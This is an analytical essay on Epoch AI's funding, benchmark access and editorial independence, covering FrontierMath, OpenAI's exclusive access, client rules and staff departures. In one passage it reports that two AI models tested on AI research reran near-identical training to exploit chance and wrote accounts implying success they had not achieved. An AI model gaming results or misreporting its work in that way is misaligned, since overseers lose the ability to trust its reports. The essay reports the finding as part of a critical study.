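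The corrections also provide a weak test of whether OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions. A model that had learned a wrong answer from the old key would lose that point once Epoch corrected the key. The rankings were similar before and after the corrections, which gives no sign of memorisation, but rankings are too coarse to rule it out.

The newsletter issue that announced the corrected version did not mention OpenAI. Epoch discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page and lists the audit among its paid work on another page, but a reader has to visit both to learn that OpenAI owns the problems and also paid for the corrections.

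Twelve of the 338 problems are now public, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4. Epoch says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the benchmark. If the original terms still apply and OpenAI received the corrected solutions, it has the answers to about four-fifths of the problems. The exact number depends on how many of the 12 removed problems came from the holdout sets. The conflict-of-interest statement under the 2024 announcement doesn't clarify OpenAI's current access, because it still refers to an "upcoming version" with a placeholder for the date.

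#### Benchmarks since the promises

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch first released as a pilot of 14 problems in early 2026, comes much closer to what Epoch had promised. The problems are public, and no mathematician had solved them when Epoch chose them, so Epoch had no answer key to give to a favoured company. It instead sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the pilot announcement, opens by naming Schmidt Sciences as the funder and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. If the verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three then have the right to publish it jointly.

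By July 2026 the benchmark had grown to 50 problems, and AI had solved three of them, according to the 31 July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch is the sole owner and that anyone may buy access to the verifiers, but that only OpenAI has done so to date.

So OpenAI again had something its competitors lacked, though this time they could buy it too. With a verifier, a company can check thousands of attempts automatically instead of emailing each one to Epoch. Some verifiers are simple enough that a competitor could write its own, while others rely on specialised mathematical software. Epoch doesn't publish the price, so it is hard to tell whether a university group could afford one. Sales to OpenAI help pay for the benchmark, which gives Epoch a reason to keep OpenAI happy even though Epoch owns the problems.

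MirrorCode, a software engineering benchmark funded by METR, raises fewer concerns about access. It tests whether AI models can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Epoch made 22 of the 25 target programs public and kept three as a private test, and METR doesn't sell a model that could benefit from a high score. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), on METR's site, announced that METR had funded and co-developed the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* also names the grant. But the disclosure on Epoch's page leaves out board member Ajeya Cotra's job at METR.

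Epoch went further in September, when it released a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the problems and all the code for running the test are public, so every developer has the same access. Epoch tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and used over $220,000 worth of computing in total on its attempts with that model. The announcement names no sponsor and gives no source for the computing. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 computing grant from July could have paid for it, or OpenAI could have provided free access. If OpenAI did, Epoch should have said so, because its promise to name funders would mean little if it covered only cash.

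Outsiders cannot easily check whether Epoch has kept its promise to inform contributors in advance. Anyone who offered a problem after the Open Problems pilot came out could first read about the Schmidt grant and the sale of verifiers. There is no public record of what Epoch told the mathematicians who contributed the first 14 problems or those who wrote Tier 4. The original contributors' complaints became public in January 2025, but no similar complaints about the later benchmarks have become public.

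## Epoch AI's rules on impartiality, tested against its record

After the FrontierMath affair, Epoch AI promised to name its sponsors and disclose who has access to its benchmarks. It also has broader rules on politics, publishing and clients, most of which are on its funding page. Some of these rules are much firmer than others.

Epoch AI's firmest rules are on politics. It does not lobby or make policy recommendations. As an organisation, it takes no position on whether AI progress is good for the world, and it accepts projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is public understanding. It also commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry, although it may leave small contracts off its client list. Its rule on publication is looser, since it says in *Making sense of AI* that it publishes all its research by default, which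 leaves room for exceptions.

Before taking a client, Epoch asks itself six questions:

| Question | How firmly Epoch commits itself |
|---|---|
| Will the client make important decisions about AI? | It "prefers" such clients, especially governments |
| Will the project deepen understanding of AI? | It chooses questions it believes are important |
| Will the work be public? | It "prioritizes" public work, with exceptions such as sensitive advice to governments |
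| Will Epoch have full editorial independence over publishable outputs? | It "cares deeply" about this |
| Can Epoch learn from the client? | It "prioritizes" such clients |
| Is it a good deal? | It "aims" to charge at least as much as industry consultants |

None of these is a condition, so Epoch could accept a client that wanted a veto over a report without breaking a rule, though it would be going against its stated preferences. The question about editorial independence covers only "publishable" work, so it doesn't apply to anything that Epoch and a client agree to keep private.

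The question about editorial independence is fairly new. It was not among the five client questions that Epoch AI published in June 2025, in a post by Sevilla. Epoch probably had editorial independence in practice, since the FrontierMath contract already let it publish any model's score, and it reported complete editorial independence in a test that xAI paid for in July 2025. Sevilla's post also warned that Epoch could not reveal company secrets or details of upcoming regulation, but the current page no longer includes that warning.

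### Neutrality is a separate claim

Epoch claims to be both neutral and independent, and evidence for one claim does little to support the other. Neutrality means taking no side, while independence means that nobody else decides what you publish. A campaign group funded by its members' fees can be independent and openly partisan, and a government statistician can be neutral even if a minister decides which figures are published.

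Epoch uses compute thresholds to illustrate what it means by neutrality. Some AI rules apply only to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. As training runs grow, more developers cross a fixed threshold. Epoch says it might estimate how many developers a rule would affect, and point out that keeping the rule's scope limited would require a higher threshold. This isn't a recommendation, because a legislator who wants to cover more developers can read the same estimate and leave the threshold unchanged.

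But the example also shows how a factual statement can favour one side. Many developers want limited scope. A legislator worried about dangerous models might care more that a higher threshold would exempt models the old one was meant to catch, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing power as training methods improve. Both this and the original statement can be true, but an analyst who published only the original would help the opponents of regulation, even without recommending anything.

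The same applies to the choice of topics. In its newsletter of 8 October 2026, Epoch AI reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Supporters of stricter export controls could use that figure. The same issue linked to an analysis showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, which is more useful to people who think fears of AI hacking are exaggerated. A reader can judge Epoch's neutrality only by looking at many such findings.

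Epoch doesn't require its staff to be neutral, and Sevilla wrote that it encourages them to offer personal opinions. Its *Gradient Updates* newsletter publishes commentary and some speculation under individual authors' names. This is sensible, though a hurried journalist may well attribute a researcher's guess to Epoch.

#### What outsiders say

Epoch AI itself selected much of the readily available praise for its work. Its impact reports for 2024 and 2025 contain 13 testimonials, four of them from people connected to its donors or clients. Luke Muehlhauser works for Coefficient Giving, a donor. Rohin Shah works for Google DeepMind, a client, and Rishi Bommasani's colleagues at Stanford run the AI Index, another client. Nat Friedman paid for the FrontierMath pilot, but Epoch AI identified him beside his testimonial only as the former head of GitHub.

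Most of the 13 praise the usefulness of Epoch's work without addressing whether it is neutral. The clearest exception is Abi Olvera's remark about trust among "all camps" in Washington. Friedman's comment is more informative than most, despite his connection, because he described checking the work. He said that several times he thought he had found an error, then went through Epoch's notebooks and saw that Epoch was right.

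News coverage can also repeat Epoch's description of itself. Its *For press* page gives journalists a ready-made paragraph that calls it "an independent research nonprofit". The page names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as "collaborators" without mentioning that both are paying clients.

The range of people who use Epoch's data is better evidence of its impartiality than the testimonials. Epoch AI lists a citation in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by forecasters who fear that AI could escape human control. The chief executives of Microsoft and Google have also cited its data. People with such different views probably wouldn't rely on the same source if they thought it favoured their opponents. But they all expect AI to advance quickly, so their trust is weak evidence that Epoch doesn't overestimate the speed of progress. Endorsements from people who think AI is overhyped would be more convincing.

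### Editorial independence in published work

*AI in 2030*, the report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a welcome conclusion for a company spending heavily on AI, so it may at first look as if the client got the answer it wanted. In a summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI considered six reasons why AI training might stop growing, including shortages of data and electricity and a loss of investment. It ruled out few of them entirely but expected none to end the growth.

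Epoch AI had reached a similar view in an August 2024 report, for which it lists no client. In that report, Epoch estimated that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would probably be possible by 2030. The report for Google DeepMind projected runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, half as large. The first figure is an estimate of what power, chips, data and communication delays would allow, and the second extends current trends, so they are not competing forecasts. But the paid report assumed no more growth than Epoch had already judged feasible.

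Google DeepMind could have influenced the report's subject more than its conclusion. The full version, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, has chapters on software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, and an appendix on how AI could reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but no chapter on misuse or job losses. Epoch said it concentrated on scientific research because the field has good benchmarks, produces valuable work, adopts technology quickly and had been declared a focus by leading AI companies. These are good reasons, but they led to a report about what AI companies hope to achieve.

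The summary includes points that a promotional report would probably leave out. Epoch expected few if any drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from today's AI tools. It also noted that one study found AI slowed programmers down by 20%, and that this study arguably had the most thorough method of the seven Epoch considered.

Epoch added a disclaimer that the conclusions were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect Google DeepMind's position. This mainly protects the company, and it leaves open whether Google DeepMind could ask for changes to a draft. Epoch was clearer in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, another job for Google, where it said it had kept editorial control. It reported a record score, but also limited creativity and some trouble with citations. Epoch used the same note to advertise the service to other developers, who will presumably look at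 how it treated Google before they buy.

#### OpenAI's o3

Epoch's test of o3 is stronger evidence, because the result embarrassed a client, OpenAI. Crouse reported that Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and that the model scored about 10%, against the 25.2% OpenAI had announced the previous December. OpenAI had by then also commissioned Tier 4, so Epoch had something to lose by publishing.

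The two scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning benchmark, reports that OpenAI confirmed the public model was different from the December preview and said it could not use as much computing power per question.

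If the new set kept nearly all the old problems, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 correct answers out of 180. If the same model had solved all of those again and none of the added problems, it would still have scored nearly 16% on the set of 290. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model or in how the companies ran it.

ARC Prize's results support this explanation. The preview had scored 76% on ARC Prize's first benchmark with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the public o3 scored 53% at its medium setting. The score fell sharply even though OpenAI did not own that benchmark. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public data, which may have raised the earlier scores.

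Epoch was generous to OpenAI in listing only innocent explanations for the gap. It left out the possibility that access to the problems had helped OpenAI. The later Tier 4 results showed no sign that it had, but nobody knew that in April 2025.

#### Unflattering results for paying clients and others

xAI paid for Epoch's July 2025 test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch reported a score of 2% on Tier 4. Connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch's rules generally counted those as wrong, so xAI had grounds to ask for a delay or a kinder method. Epoch said that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and published all results regardless of performance. Of all its paid projects, this is the best evidence that a client's money did not buy a good result.

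Epoch has also published weak results for two leading developers' models on whether AI can do AI research, a question that matters a great deal to both developers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a trained model. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

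Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores, and their write-ups implied success they had not achieved. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, despite having prior knowledge of it.

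Neither company appears on Epoch's client list as paying for this study, though OpenAI was a client for other work that year. The finding also went against Epoch's financial incentive to show that AI is advancing quickly. The misleading write-ups, however, support the case for spending money on AI safety. Owen and Bye's decision to lead with 15% hurt OpenAI, but they also reported the 35% and explained the difference.

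The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Epoch AI's findings sometimes support developers' claims. In an earlier comparison, Epoch checked the scores eight developers had reported for their own models on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. No score differed from Epoch's by more than three percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

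#### The price of access

Epoch's freedom to publish depends partly on the information and access it requests from companies. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, which most outsiders never see. Epoch doesn't need such access to measure a public model's mathematics score.

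Companies might not offer both deep access and full freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Only weeks earlier, both had publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators. Sevilla had already written in June 2025 that Epoch was considering testing unreleased models but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. Epoch has since tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before release. A statement like the one on Grok 4 should accompany every such test.

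#### Work that nobody sees

All these cases come from work that Epoch published, so they show that clients didn't block those results. If a client had suppressed a report, outsiders wouldn't see it. Epoch also gives clients private reports and consultations, and outsiders can't compare that advice with what it says in public. They also can't tell whether Epoch avoided any studies because a funder or client might dislike the answer.

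Epoch could make suppression easier to detect by announcing each commissioned study when it accepts the work and stating whether it will publish the results. Readers could then ask about any report that failed to appear. This would not address studies that Epoch never considered. The best remedy for that problem is probably a wider range of funders.

### Investments in AI and chip companies

Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which it describes as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, these stocks will probably rise just as demand for Epoch's research grows and staff and computing become more expensive.

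The objection is that Epoch studies the businesses it invests in. It estimates chip sales, tracks data centres and forecasts how long the AI boom can last. If investors believed a gloomy forecast from Epoch, its savings could lose value. Epoch also knows its results before investors do. It does not disclose the size of its investments or name the companies on its funding page, and it has published no rule against trading before a release.

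Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, has a stricter policy. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars staff from owning AI-focused funds or individual stocks in companies the outlet covers, though they may own broad index funds. Epoch's disclosure concerns the organisation's money and leaves out what its researchers may own.

The investments are probably a smaller source of bias than Epoch's dependence on one funder. If Epoch had $2 million in these stocks and they rose by half, the $1 million gain would be less than a twentieth of its October 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving. But the investments would be much easier to give up than that funding, and Epoch may not need them as a hedge if its largest funder's wealth already rises with AI companies.

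Epoch AI has also dropped the "Conflict of Interest" heading under which it used to mention the stocks, and now discusses them in answer to the question "Do you invest in AI?"

### Mechanize and other departures

Three other employees left with Besiroglu in 2025 to found Mechanize. The start-up creates data that developers can use to automate people's work. In the view of readers worried about AI safety, employees of a group funded to help the world understand AI had left to speed up its development.

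One critic cited the departures to dispute Epoch's central argument, Sevilla's claim that people would make better decisions on average if they knew more about AI. The critic replied that Epoch's staff knew far more than most people, and that several of them had just made what the critic considered a terrible decision. Four people can't disprove a claim about averages, but the critic found a real weakness in the argument, which is that good information also helps people pursue goals that others think dangerous.

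Sevilla answered the wider criticism by saying that Epoch was not a company incubator and that it was natural for staff to move in new directions. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. He wrote that Epoch was happy to employ people with different beliefs about AI as long as their work fitted its mission. The two departures suggest that Epoch had hired some people who did not agree with its donors who were concerned about AI risk.

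Epoch's published rules are less reassuring about independence because they don't deal with a researcher's future employers or customers. Mechanize's natural customers are AI developers, the same companies whose models Epoch tests. A researcher who hopes to sell to those companies one day has a reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no evidence that this affected FrontierMath or any other project.

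Epoch has a policy for staff who want to make money from work they did there. Sevilla wrote that it "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price", giving priority to its mission. He didn't say who would decide what was fair, which matters when the buyer is a co-founder negotiating with former colleagues over research that donors paid for. US tax law penalises insiders who receive more than fair value from a charity, and it continues to treat former leaders as insiders for five years. Sevilla's post mentions no such deal with Mechanize. If Epoch makes one, the two outside directors should approve the price, and Epoch should publish it.
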